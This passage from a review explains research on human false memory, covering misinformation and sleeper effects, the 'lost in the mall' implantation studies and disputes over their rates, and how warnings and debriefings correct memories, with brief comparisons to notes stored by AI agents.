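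This may also be why the form of the misinformation matters. In five experiments published in 1994, Zaragoza and Lane found that misled people sometimes came to believe they had seen suggested items. The size of the effect varied considerably, and it was larger when the suggestions came in questions about the event than in a narrative. A witness asked whether another car passed the Datsun at the yield sign has to mentally replay the scene to answer, and may place the false sign in it while doing so.

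Source errors can also hide a correct memory. Belli and colleagues suggest that the detail from the story often comes to mind first because people read it more recently and paid it more attention. If the test offers that detail as an answer, people who mistake it for something they saw have no reason to search their memory further. They keep searching when the test leaves it out, and may then recall the original detail. People misled by the story also take longer to choose the right answer on tests that leave out the story's detail, which is consistent with a longer search.

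### The sleeper effect

Sources also affect how much people believe a claim, including claims about things they never witnessed. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues compared the opinions of US soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with those of soldiers who had not. The two groups' opinions differed more nine weeks after the film than five days after it. The researchers called this delayed increase the sleeper effect. They suspected that soldiers had at first discounted the film as propaganda, and had later remembered its message but not its source.

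Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested this by giving Yale students the same articles attributed to different sources. Each student read four articles, each with its source named at the end. An article about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% considered trustworthy. The main analysis covers 61 students who gave their opinions before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The table shows the percentage of cases in which opinion moved towards the article, minus the percentage in which it moved away.

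| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after reading | 23.0 | 6.6 |
| Change over the next four weeks | −10.7 | +7.4 |
| Total after four weeks | 12.3 | 14.0 |

Students learned the facts equally well from trusted and distrusted sources, and forgot them at about the same rate. A distrusted name initially affected whether they accepted the article, but this effect had disappeared after four weeks.

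The increase for distrusted sources was small, about nine of 122 cases, and it did not occur for every topic. On the future of cinemas, students moved further away from the distrusted source's view. The statistical test that Hovland and Weiss report compares the two changes over time, so it does not establish that the increase for distrusted sources, taken alone, was more than chance.

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) distinguishes relative from absolute sleeper effects. In a relative effect, a discredited message may only lose influence more slowly than a trusted one. In an absolute effect, people who received the discredited message agree with it more as time passes, and their agreement increases more than that of people who never received it. Only an absolute effect means that the message itself has gained influence. Hovland and Weiss had no group that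 read nothing, so they could not rule out a general shift in opinion.

Some reviewers in the 1970s thought the absolute sleeper effect was so unreliable that researchers should stop looking for it. Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis of 72 data sets from 24 reports indicates that the effect depends on the circumstances. A discredited message gained influence over time when its arguments were persuasive and people initially had a strong reason to doubt it. A message with weak arguments has no influence to recover, and if the reason for doubt is weak, people are already persuaded, so there is little room for an increase. The increase was also larger among people who were more able or motivated to think about the message, and among those who learned of the reason to doubt it only after receiving it.

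One explanation for the last condition is that people who know beforehand that a source is unreliable may pay little attention to its arguments, and so have less to remember later. People who hear the arguments first have already thought them through when the warning comes. In 17 experiments, Anthony Pratkanis, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues found the effect mostly when the warning followed the message. They proposed that the message and the reason for doubt act like two opposing messages. If the two start out about equally strong and the doubt fades faster, belief rises, even though the warning came later.

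The doubt can fade even when people remember the source. Hovland and Weiss asked students to name the author of each article. Among those who had not already agreed with a distrusted source, 93% could name it immediately and 55% could still do so four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss concluded that the doubt can fade once the name stops coming to mind when people think about the topic. In 1953 Kelman and Hovland found that reminding people of the source at the later test brought back the difference between trusted and distrusted speakers. A source test helps eyewitnesses in a similar way, by getting them to use information about the source that they would otherwise have left out.

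The two kinds of experiment measure different errors, however. Hovland and Weiss's students gave more weight to an argument about atomic submarines once they had stopped connecting it with Pravda, but they never claimed to have seen one. Belli and colleagues' students falsely remembered seeing something, and that error can change a belief much more.

### How much difference the source makes

An invented example shows the size of that difference. A resident wonders whether a neighbour was at a street party and starts out thinking there is a 20% chance. That is odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. New evidence changes the odds according to how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true:

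new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose the resident remembers a rumour that the neighbour was there. Such a rumour might spread 30% of the time if the neighbour was there and 20% of the time if not, since people mix up names and repeat guesses. A memory of seeing the neighbour is much stronger evidence. The resident might have one 90% of the time if the neighbour was there and only 3% of the time if not, by mistaking someone else for the neighbour.

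| What the resident takes the memory to be | Calculation | New odds | Chance that the neighbour was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rumour | 0.25 × 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Something they saw | 0.25 × 0.90 / 0.03 | 7.5 | 88% |

Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 7.5 become 7.5 / 8.5. If the resident heard the rumour and later remembers it as something they saw, their belief rises to 88% when it should be 27%. The calculation is correct in both rows, so the resident could check their reasoning and find no error.

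The sleeper effect works the same way on a smaller scale. If the rumour came from someone who would have spread it whether or not it was true, the two probabilities are equal and the chance should stay at 20%. A resident who no longer connects the rumour with that person may treat it as an ordinary rumour and raise their estimate to 27%.

Even partial doubt about the source changes the result. If the resident thinks there is a one-in-five chance that they saw the neighbour and a four-in-five chance that they only heard the rumour, the weighted average of the two results is 0.2 × 88% + 0.8 × 27%, or about 39%. That is 12 points higher than the rumour alone justifies, even though the resident still thinks it was probably just a rumour.

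## Studies that implant whole events, and the dispute over how often they succeed

Implantation studies go further than the misinformation experiments by trying to make someone remember an entire event that never happened. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) reports that psychologists devised these studies out of concern that some memories of childhood abuse recovered in therapy were false.

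### Lost in the mall

*The Formation of False Memories* (Loftus and Pickrell, 1995) describes an early trial with a 14-year-old boy named Chris. His older brother helped invent a story in which Chris, aged five, got lost in a shopping mall and an elderly man rescued him. Chris wrote about this event and three real ones every day for five days. A few weeks later he described the man's blue flannel shirt and glasses, and rated the memory 8 out of 11 for clarity, higher than two of the real ones. When he learned that one of the four events was false, he guessed one of the real ones.

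The full study had 24 participants, aged 18 to 53. Each took part with a relative, usually a parent or sibling, who described three real events from when the participant was between four and six, leaving out traumatic events and stories the family often told. The relative also said where the family used to shop, who went along and which shops the child liked, and confirmed that the child had not been lost in a mall at around age five.

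The researchers used these details to write a false story. In every version the child was lost for a long time in a mall or large store, cried, got help from an elderly woman and was reunited with the family. One woman read that she had run ahead to queue for a blueberry ICEE at the Bremerton K-Mart.

Participants then received a booklet of the four stories, with the false one always third. They wrote down what they remembered of each event, or that they did not remember it. One to two weeks later, an interviewer asked them to recall the events again, using fragments of the stories as cues. The interviewer was friendly but pressed for details, and encouraged them to keep thinking about the events without discussing them with anyone. They had a second interview after another week or two. When it ended, the researchers revealed that one story was false and asked them to guess which.

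Seven of the 24 participants reported remembering at least part of the false event in the booklet, and six (25%) still did in both interviews. The five of them with complete ratings gave the false event an average clarity of 3.6 out of 10 in the second interview, compared with 6.3 for real events. Nineteen of the 24 correctly guessed which story was false, though some may have worked it out by elimination. One woman picked the false story because she knew the other three events had happened, but said she still remembered walking around the dressing rooms and not finding her mother.

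Loftus and Pickrell called the result an "existence proof" and made no claim about how many people could be misled. Their count also included partial memories, which could include speculation about how the event might have happened.

They explained the false memories as source errors. On their account, a person first stores the story with a tag marking it as a suggestion. The tag then deteriorates, and the story merges with real memories of malls and with things the person has heard about lost children. They did not test this explanation in the study.

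### The Irish replication

Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the study in Ireland with 123 participants, using online surveys and video interviews. They counted a memory as full if the participant substantially remembered the event, and as partial if there was some element of remembering, however minor. Speculation alone did not count.

Coders judged that 15% of participants had a false memory at the booklet stage, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second. That 35% was 43 people, 10 with full memories and 33 with partial ones. The rate had not risen between stages in the 1995 study. Murphy and colleagues think it may have risen this time because they trained their interviewers to encourage people to imagine and speculate.

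The categories were hard to apply even with definitions. Two coders independently judged each transcript, and their agreement was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third coder settled the disagreements.

Just before revealing the deception, the interviewers asked participants whether they remembered being lost, and 17 (14%) said yes. Eight of them had already reported a memory in the booklet, so at most nine people (7% of the sample) first reported one during the interviews. The booklet may have planted the other eight memories, or some of those people may really have been lost.

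### Believing that something happened and remembering it

Another 64 participants (52%) said they did not remember being lost but believed it had happened. People can believe in an event without remembering it, as almost everyone does with their own birth. Recollection also involves mentally reliving the event, with some sense of what it looked, sounded or felt like. Greene and colleagues report earlier findings that sensory and emotional detail predicts whether people recollect an event, while plausibility predicts whether they believe it happened.

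A participant who trusts their mother may therefore accept her supposed account without any change in what they can recall. That is reasonable given what the researchers told them, but it can still have consequences. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which believing in a good or bad childhood experience with a food changed what people intended to eat, whether or not they remembered it. An agent's stored note resembles such a belief, because the agent can act on "buys coffee from Northgate" without any record of a purchase.

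Conversely, a person can stop believing that an event took place but still experience it as a memory, which is called a nonbelieved memory. Greene and colleagues give the example of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who remembered his nanny fighting off a kidnapper. He later learned that she had invented the story, but he could still picture the attack. Immediately after the researchers in the Irish study explained the deception, 13 participants said they still remembered being lost, although nine of them no longer believed it had happened.

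### Why later papers quote different totals

Implantation studies of healthy young adults have reported success rates from 0% to 65%, partly because each team decided for itself what counted as a false memory. In *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (2016), Scoboria, Wade and colleagues therefore recoded the original transcripts of 423 participants with a single scheme. The false events included a hot-air balloon ride, a prank on a teacher and a punch bowl spilled at a wedding. They could not include the 1995 mall study because its transcripts no longer existed.

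Coders rated how far each person accepted the event, how much they pictured it and how much they added to the story. The table shows the results.

| Category | What the transcript showed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robust memory | High acceptance, moderate imagery and added detail | 11.1% |
| Full memory | Moderate acceptance, imagery and added detail | 10.8% |
| Partial memory | Moderate acceptance, with any imagery and added detail | 8.5% |
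| Accepted only | Some acceptance, but too little sign of remembering | 23.0% |
| Rejected | A vivid picture of the event, but the person denied remembering it | 10.4% |
| No memory | No acceptance | 36.2% |

The first two rows add up to 22%, the average quoted in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025). Adding partial memories gives 30%, the figure in Murphy and colleagues' paper. Including people who only accepted the event raises the total to 53%, but that is no longer a rate of false memories.

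Greene and colleagues write that nearly half of the participants reported a full or partial memory. The closest figure in the analysis is 46.1%, which applies to 89 people in three studies. Those studies included personal details in the story, guided participants in imagining the event and did not show them a doctored photograph of it. The rate in the other conditions was 26.3%. Photographs may reduce the rate by limiting what people can imagine. However, participants were not randomly assigned across the eight studies, so other differences between the studies could explain part of the gap.

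Scoboria and colleagues warn against treating any of these totals as a maximum, because some of the conditions they pooled were not designed to produce many false memories. For the same reason, the 30% figure is not an estimate of how likely a particular person is to form one.

The same distinction explains the highest well-known figure. In 2015 Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of students developed rich false memories of committing a crime between the ages of 11 and 14. The interviewer suggested a false crime to half of the 60 students and another false emotional event to the other half. Over three weekly interviews, the interviewer claimed to have additional information, left long pauses and guided the students in picturing the scene. A report counted as a false memory if it contained at least ten details, including some that the interviewer had not supplied, and the student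 said afterwards that they had believed the event happened. A student who believed the interviewer and speculated at length could meet both conditions.

Drouin and colleagues describe a later recoding of Shaw and Porter's transcripts. Under Scoboria and colleagues' scheme, 26% of the students in the crime group had false memories, and another 43% accepted that the event had happened but didn't meet the standard for remembering it. Together, that is nearly the 70% originally reported. A second scheme put false memories at 30%. Shaw and Porter had persuaded most of their students that they had broken the law, but only about eight of the 30 seemed to remember doing it.

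### Were some of the memories real?

In *Lost in the Mall?* (2024), Andrews and Brewin reanalysed the 43 Irish transcripts that coders had classed as false memories. They checked each one for six details of the false story: being lost for a long time, crying, the mall or store, the elderly woman, the reunion and the child's age. According to Drouin and colleagues, participants with full memories explicitly recalled an average of 2.7 of the six details, and those with partial memories recalled 1.1. 20% of the full memories and 58% of the partial ones did not include being lost.

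Those percentages correspond to 21 people. If a false memory counts only when the person remembers getting lost, the false memory rate in the Irish study falls from 35% to 18%.

Andrews and Brewin also found that about half of the 43 had described other experiences that might have been real, such as being lost somewhere else or left behind. Taking both problems into account, they concluded that the rate might be as low as 4%, or about five people.

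Some of these experiences were plausibly real. Murphy and colleagues excluded a further 63 people, about a third of everyone who started the study, because a relative said they might once have been lost in a shopping centre. An event that common must have happened to some of the remaining participants without the relative knowing or remembering, but the transcripts can't show how many. Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory*, an announcement from Andrews's university, states that half of those judged to have false memories had been lost before. That goes further than the evidence, since nobody checked these accounts against an independent record. Murphy and colleagues found only three participants who reported the memory from the booklet stage until after the deception was revealed, and leaving them out lowers the rate only to 33%. But this test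 would miss anyone who first recalled a real incident during an interview.

*Still Lost in the Mall*, a reply from a group that includes Loftus, argues that a false memory should be expected to contain pieces of real ones, because people build all memories partly from general knowledge and other experiences. If a participant once got lost at a beach but now remembers it happening in Dunnes Stores with an elderly lady, the memory is false even though the fear in it is genuine. This is a good answer when the participant has moved a real experience into the suggested setting, but not when they only described the beach.

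Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, object to the list of details. As Drouin and colleagues summarise the argument, counting gives the name of the shopping centre the same weight as being lost, and ignores how clear the memory seemed to the participant. None of the people with full memories mentioned being five years old, a detail that rarely comes up in conversation. A similar count for the participants' real events would help settle this by showing how many of the main details people usually mention when they remember something.

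Studies of less common events are better evidence that participants aren't only recalling real experiences, because parents are unlikely to forget such events. Drouin and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Ira Hyman and colleagues told 51 students about one of three false events, such as spilling punch on a bride's parents. Nobody recalled the event in the first interview, but about 18% did in the second and 25% in the third. In a 2002 study, 10 of 20 students reported clear or partial memories of a balloon ride after seeing a doctored photograph of themselves in the basket. These studies are strong evidence that implantation is possible, but their rates depend on how the researchers classified partial memories.

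Andrews and Brewin's reanalysis is most persuasive against the claim that a third of people can be led to remember a whole event, because most of the memories in the Irish study were fragments. The replies establish that a fragment can still be false. This is enough to support the original claim that false memories can be implanted, but not to show that 35% of people come to remember a whole false event.

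### What a court would make of such memories

The dispute matters most in trials, where lawyers and expert witnesses cite the mall study to question memories of abuse. *Is It Time To Leave The Shopping Mall Behind* (2025), a commentary on the reanalysis, asks whether laboratory definitions of false memory apply to such cases. Royal Holloway's announcement says that a court is unlikely to accept evidence from a witness who does not confidently say they remember the event.

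The Irish participants were less confident about the false memory than about real events. Those whom the coders judged to have a false memory rated their willingness to testify about it at 3.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.7 for real events. Those who themselves said they remembered being lost rated it at 5.3.

Other people found their accounts easier to believe. Murphy and colleagues showed interview extracts to 1,006 mock jurors, who thought the event had really happened in 70% of cases where the participant claimed to remember it and 58% of cases where the participant neither remembered nor believed it. The jurors weren't warned that any event might be false, so they seem to have mostly trusted the premise of the interview. Their answers are weak evidence that the false memories were vivid, but they suggest that an invented event can gain credibility simply because an interviewer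 discusses it as fact.

In *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025), Andrews and Brewin tell general readers that completely false memories are not easy to implant. That is a fair reading of studies that used two or three short interviews. Scoboria and colleagues think memories of abuse would probably be harder to implant than memories of a childhood prank, but they point out that the pressure in these experiments was brief and fairly mild compared with what people may face elsewhere.

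### Implantation without a relative

In all these studies, a relative makes the false story credible to participants and confirms to researchers that it never happened. In 2022, Henry Otgaar and colleagues introduced blind implantation, a method that involves no relatives. If participants accept an event without believing that a parent reported it, trust in their parents cannot be the reason. But without a parent to confirm that the event never took place, researchers need another way to rule out real experiences, such as asking participants about their childhood before suggesting anything.

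## Trials of ways to protect or correct human memory

Police can rarely keep a witness away from news reports and other witnesses, but they can warn the witness about possible misinformation before an interview. Psychologists call this a post-warning because it comes after the misinformation, usually just before the memory test.

### What a warning achieves on average

Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 155 effect sizes from 25 papers on post-warnings. They measured the misinformation effect as an odds ratio, which compares questions with and without misinformation:

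odds ratio = odds of a correct answer without misinformation / odds with misinformation

If people answer 80% of ordinary questions correctly and 60% of those with misinformation, the odds of a correct answer are 80/20 = 4 and 60/40 = 1.5, so the odds ratio is 4/1.5 = 2.67. A ratio of 1 means that misinformation made no difference.

In experiments that directly compared warned and unwarned people, warnings reduced the ratio for remembering original details from 3.40 to 1.47, and a similar ratio for reporting the false details from 4.84 to 2.10. Blank and Launay divide each lower ratio by the higher one and describe both changes as a reduction to 43% of the original size. That figure is harder to interpret than the average percentages of correct answers, because a ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect.

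| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Details with misinformation | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Other details | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Gap | 23.2 points | 8.1 points |

Warnings closed about two-thirds of the gap. Most of the change came from people doing 11.8 points better on the details with misinformation. The other 3.3 points came from them doing slightly worse on the other details, a drop that was not statistically significant.

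The size of that drop varied. In one of the earliest trials, from 1982, Greene, Flynn and Loftus told people that the police cadet who wrote a report was inexperienced. Accuracy rose from 22% to 28% on details with misinformation but fell from 90% to 58% on the other details. Each group had only about 18 people, but the example shows how a warning can shrink the misinformation effect without helping people remember much more.

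On average, though, warned people gave more correct answers. Few of these results came from tests that offer only the true and the false detail, where people can answer correctly just by rejecting the false one. About 40% came from recall tests, where people had to produce the answer themselves.

### Types of warning

Blank and Launay sort warnings by how precisely they locate the errors. The mildest warning is that an account may contain errors, and a stronger one is that it does. An opposition warning is that every relevant answer in the account is wrong. The most precise warnings identify the false detail, as when Daniel Wright told people in a 1993 experiment that the woman in the slides had not eaten cereal.

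A warning, whether general or specific, can also discredit the source, for example by revealing that the driver involved in an accident wrote the account of it. Researchers can instead explain how and why they planted false details. Blank and Launay call this enlightenment, and it resembles the debriefing that normally ends an experiment.

Each odds ratio below is the median of the individual results that Blank and Launay list for that type, not weighted by sample size. The number of results is in brackets. The last two types overlap with the others.

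| Warning | Remembering the original detail | Reporting the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 (19) | 7.8 (43) |
| Errors are possible | 2.0 (5) | 3.9 (16) |
| Errors are certain | 1.4 (18) | 1.8 (24) |
| No relevant answer in the account is right | 1.0 (9) | 3.8 (12) |
| The false detail is named | 2.0 (8) | 0.5 (1) |
| The deception is explained | 0.9 (7) | 1.0 (5) |
| The source is discredited | 1.0 (3) | 2.1 (11) |

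These figures compare different experiments, and single papers distort some of them. Four of the 12 results for reporting false details after opposition warnings come from a study of young children who had heard a rumour. Without those four results, the median is 2.0. Seven of the eight results for remembering the original detail after a warning that names the false one come from a single paper. In Wright's experiment, such a warning reduced choices of the false detail from 43% to 2%.

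In Blank and Launay's weighted analysis, only explaining the deception worked reliably better than other warnings, and it left no significant misinformation effect. That result rests on three papers, two of them by Blank, and the advantage fell just short of significance in a more cautious analysis. How precise a warning was made no significant difference once the researchers removed the rumour study, and discrediting the source made no clear difference.

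Police usually don't know which details are false, so they can seldom use the most precise warnings. They can still warn about possible errors, and such warnings were not significantly less effective than the others, although there were too few studies to rule out a difference. *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (Spearing, Mah and colleagues, 2024) tested instructions designed for real interviews, where nobody can say that a particular source was wrong. Across two experiments with 422 participants, those who received the instructions showed a smaller misinformation effect and were less overconfident when they felt most certain.

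### Marking the doubtful questions

A general warning doesn't tell people which of their memories it applies to. In *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence* (2017), Higham, Blank and Luna tested a warning that did. They showed 48 students 15 slides of a staged murder, each followed by a written description with one false detail. Before a 30-question test, all the students read that the descriptions contained errors. Half of them also saw the questions marked in red for the 15 details the descriptions had got wrong and in green for the other 15.

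Students who received only the general warning were still less accurate on questions with misinformation than on the others. Students with coloured questions showed no significant difference in accuracy between the two types.

Higham and colleagues attribute this to how people understand the task. Someone who assumes that the slides and descriptions agree will search for one familiar detail and report it. A warning gives them a reason to look for two conflicting details and work out where each came from. But if only one detail comes to mind, a person with a general warning may decide that the question is safe and stop searching, while a person who sees a red question has a reason to continue.

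The students' reports fit this explanation. In both groups, students reported noticing a conflict on 38% of the questions with misinformation. When they noticed one, they were nearly always right, and more accurate than on questions without misinformation. When students with only the general warning didn't notice a conflict, they were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Conflicts are easier to notice when the original detail is memorable, but noticing still predicted accuracy after the researchers accounted for this.

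A student who saw a red question might also have picked whichever answer felt less familiar. To make that harder, the researchers repeated the experiment with 44 students who had to write their own answers. Again, there was no significant misinformation effect with the coloured questions. Students recalled more true details on red questions than on green ones, which would be unlikely if the false descriptions had erased the original memories.

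Neither experiment included an unwarned group, so they can't show how much the general warning helped. In the first experiment, students who received only the general warning gave their wrong answers an average confidence of 65% when there was misinformation and 54% when there was not. With coloured questions, the figures were 67% and 68%. The gap disappeared only because students became more confident in their wrong answers to green questions. Their confidence in wrong answers to red questions did not fall. The researchers suggest that the colours may have made students more generous with confidence ratings in general.

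### How soon the warning comes

Tufts University's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* describes two experiments from 2020 with 161 people in total. Participants watched a silent film of a crime and then heard a partly false account of it. Warnings protected memory about equally well whether they came before or after the account. Brain scans during the memory test showed that warned people had more activity in visual areas linked to watching the film and less in auditory areas linked to hearing the false details. This is consistent with warnings changing which source people draw on as they remember.

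The warnings in those experiments came soon after the account. Wulff, Karanian and colleagues included a longer delay in two experiments published in 2025 as *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors*. Participants watched a 22-minute burglary from the French film *Rififi*. The next day, about half of them answered 24 questions about it. Everyone then heard an account that gave eight of the 24 details correctly, eight falsely and eight only in general terms. The warning was that the researchers had been unable to verify the account.

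The early questions mattered because answering questions about an event can make people accept more misinformation afterwards. One explanation is that the questions draw attention to particular details, so people listen more closely when the account mentions them. The warning and final test came soon after the account in the first experiment (122 people) and 24 hours after it in the second (123 people). The table shows the results on the eight false details for people who had answered the early questions.

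| Time of warning | Correct, unwarned | Correct, warned | Gave false detail, unwarned | Gave false detail, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the account | 23% | 36% | 58% | 38% |
| 24 hours later | 32% | 37% | 51% | 37% |

Wulff and colleagues concluded that the delay had eliminated the warning's benefit. The figures for correct answers support this better than those for false details, which still fell by 14 points after the late warning. The researchers found no significant effect on false details in the second experiment, but that analysis included people who had skipped the early questions. Those people gave the false detail only about 20% of the time with or without a warning, so they had less room to improve. The researchers also analysed the two experiments separately, and a significant result in only one doesn't establish that the delay caused the difference.

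Other experiments make it more likely that timing has a real effect. O'Donnell and Manley report the same pattern from three experiments in *Warning Weakens Retrieval-Enhanced Suggestibility Only When it is Given Shortly After Misinformation*. According to Wulff and colleagues, an immediate warning in that research still worked when the test came 48 hours later. A warning's effect may therefore depend on how soon it follows the misinformation, rather than on how soon the test follows the warning.

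People who receive an early warning may be able to disregard the account before they have learned it well. Alternatively, the false details may have altered the original memory or made it inaccessible by the next day. Wulff and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

A late warning doesn't always fail. Blank and Launay found no reliable link between the size of the remaining effect and the time since the misinformation. In one study, Oeberst and Blank explained the deception five weeks after people had encountered the false details. On one test, people were right about 71% of the misleading details and 83% of the others. On another, the difference was reversed, at 75% and 63%. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so this is only weak evidence that a fuller explanation can make up for a delay.

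### False details from similar events

Most of these experiments ask people to distinguish one event from one misleading account. Someone who has attended many similar meetings must also distinguish the meetings from one another. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, Smołka and Rubínová (2026) tested a general warning in this situation. They recruited 309 people and analysed data from 298.

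Participants watched four short videos of surveillance missions that followed the same plot but differed in their details. They then watched another supposed agent describe the first mission with some false details, which were either new or taken from one of the other missions. If the first mission took place in a train station café, for example, the agent might place it at a coach station, which appeared in none of the videos, or in a university building, which appeared in another video.

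Half the participants then read that reports of events can contain mistakes and that they should rely on their own memory of the first mission. Everyone wrote down what they remembered, answered specific questions and finally took a multiple-choice test.

The warning reduced acceptance of false details only on the multiple-choice test, and only when the details were new. Unwarned participants chose new false details about 25% of the time, and warned participants about 16%. For false details from other missions, the figures were 17% and 16%. The warning had no significant effect on false details when participants had to produce answers themselves, and it did not increase correct answers on any test.

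Someone who has seen only one event can reject a suggested detail by checking whether they remember seeing it. The participants had seen the university building, so that check didn't work for them. They had to remember which mission it belonged to, and people often mix up similar events even when nobody misleads them.

Details from other missions were harder to reject on only some tests. When unwarned participants answered specific questions, they gave these details 11% of the time and new false details 6% of the time. On the multiple-choice test, they chose new false details more often than details from other missions, although the overall difference was not significant. Smołka and Rubínová suggest that seeing options from all four missions made several answers feel familiar.

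The false details had also done little harm that a warning could undo, so it is unsurprising that the warning did not increase correct answers. On the specific questions, unwarned participants were right about 37% of the details that the agent had mentioned only in general terms, 35% of those it had replaced with a detail from another mission, and 39% of those it had replaced with a new one. The overall misinformation effect came mainly from better memory for details that the agent had repeated correctly.

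The weaker results without multiple-choice options fit a pattern in the meta-analysis. Blank and Launay found that, after a warning, people still reported more false details on recall tests than on recognition tests, which show them possible answers. They were cautious about this difference because they had checked many others and it could have appeared by chance. An agent that writes a free-form answer from its notes is doing something closer to recall, but the same difference may not apply to agents.

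### When warnings make people reject the truth

A misleading account usually contains some true details, and a warning can make people doubt those too. In 2007 Gerald Echterhoff and colleagues found that warned participants rejected some details the discredited source had reported correctly, even though the participants had seen them in the event. The researchers called this the tainted truth effect.

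This is compatible with the average loss of only 3.3 points in the meta-analysis, because that figure combines different kinds of comparison question. In some experiments, the account had repeated the comparison details correctly, while in others it had left them out or described them vaguely. A warning gives people less reason to doubt a detail that the source never mentioned, so the average loss can be small even if warnings considerably impair memory for true details from the discredited source.

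Wulff and colleagues' first experiment may show that harm. Among people who had answered the early questions, unwarned people were 79% accurate on details that the account repeated correctly, and warned people were 68% accurate. On details that the account described vaguely, they were 50% and 44% accurate, respectively. Over all 24 questions, unwarned people were right 51% of the time and warned people 49%, so the warning did not improve overall accuracy.

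Part of that difference could be chance. Among people who had not answered the early questions, accuracy on correctly repeated details was higher with a warning (58%) than without one (47%). In the second experiment, the warning made little difference for people who had answered those questions. Smołka and Rubínová found no significant tainted truth effect in their main analysis, though a second analysis gave some support for one on the multiple-choice test.

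Even a modest cost matters if the source is mostly right. Suppose a warning raises accuracy by 13 points on details that the source got wrong and lowers it by 11 points on details that it got right, as in the group with early questions. If f is the share of the source's details that are false, the overall change is:

change in accuracy = 13f − 11(1 − f)

The warning helps only if more than about 46% of the details are false. If one detail in ten is false, the warning makes people lose nearly ten correct answers per hundred and gain just over one. In Wulff and colleagues' experiment, half of the specific details in the tested set were false, which is probably a much higher share than in most honest accounts. A warning that helps in that kind of experiment may therefore do harm elsewhere. The green questions in Higham and colleagues' experiments reduce this problem, because people can see from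 them which memories they don't need to doubt.

### Undoing an implanted event

*Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether false memories of whole events, rather than single details, can be corrected. The researchers first implanted memories of invented but plausible childhood events, such as getting lost or running away, over three interviews. In the weak condition, the interviewer built rapport and said that the events came from the participant's parents. In the strong condition, the interviewer also guided participants in imagining the events, praised any details they gave and urged them to try harder.

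By the end of the third interview, 27% of participants in the weak condition and 56% in the strong one had a false memory. The researchers then gave two kinds of instruction, which they called sensitisation. They reminded participants that an apparent memory can come from a photograph or a relative's story, and explained that repeated requests to remember can lead people to form false memories. Greene and colleagues report that the rates fell to 15% and 23%, close to those in the first interview.

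The instructions affected memories of true events less, which suggests that participants were not just becoming sceptical about everything, as they might if the tainted truth effect explained the result.

Belief was harder to change than memory. After the instructions, about 60% of participants in the strong condition still accepted that the false event had happened, although most of them no longer appeared to remember it. They had some reason to accept it, since they still thought their parents had described it. The researchers later fully debriefed the participants, and after a year only 5% had a false memory. Greene and colleagues put the share who still either remembered or accepted a false event at about 25%. That is a large improvement, but the 5% figure excludes many people who still thought the event had happened.

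Greene and colleagues measured the effect of a standard debriefing in the Irish mall study. The interviewer revealed which event was false, said the researchers had invented it and explained why. Before the debriefing, 81 of 123 participants (66%) said they remembered being lost or believed it had happened. Immediately afterwards, 17 of the 118 who answered (14%) still said so. Three days later, 12 of 101 (12%) did.

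Belief in the event fell immediately, but memory of it faded more slowly. The share of participants who said they remembered the event fell from 14% before the debriefing to 11% immediately after it and 6% three days later. By then, only two people both remembered the event and believed it had happened, and they seemed to be thinking of another occasion when they had been lost. Participants whose false memories had been clearer and easier to recall were more likely to keep them.

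Some of the apparent change may not have been a change in memory, because 17% of participants said in the later survey they had probably or definitely exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer. The study also had no group that skipped the debriefing, so it can't show how many false memories would have faded within three days anyway. The sudden drop in belief is harder to explain by fading, because it happened within a single conversation.

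Greene and colleagues expect the remaining nonbelieved memories to do little harm, because belief influences behaviour more than the memory experience does.

### Claims that keep their influence after a retraction

Research on news and other factual claims is less encouraging. In a common experiment, people read that arson caused a fire and later read a correction, but some still believe it was arson. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Greene and colleagues also give the example of people who kept believing that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, although no evidence confirmed it.

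A witness who rejects the false detail may still remember the original, whereas someone who only read about the fire never had a true version to return to. This can be at most part of the explanation, because participants in the mall study also had no true version of the invented event, yet most of them gave up their belief in it.

The corrections also differed in how much they explained. Participants in the mall study learned who had invented the story and why, which accounted for everything they had heard. Readers told only that the fire was not arson are left without a cause, so arson may remain the best explanation they have. Blank and Launay cite a 2012 review in which Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that an alternative account explaining why the information was wrong can eliminate its continued influence. Blank and Launay note that such accounts resemble warnings that explain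 the deception, which worked best in their own analysis.

The two lines of research use different materials and measures, and Greene and colleagues did not compare their debriefing with a plain retraction, so the comparison doesn't prove that the explanation caused the difference in results. People can't delete a claim from memory when they learn that it was false, so a correction has to work while they still remember the claim. An agent's operator can delete a false note and any notes based on it, provided that someone finds them.

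## Psychological memory tests given to language models

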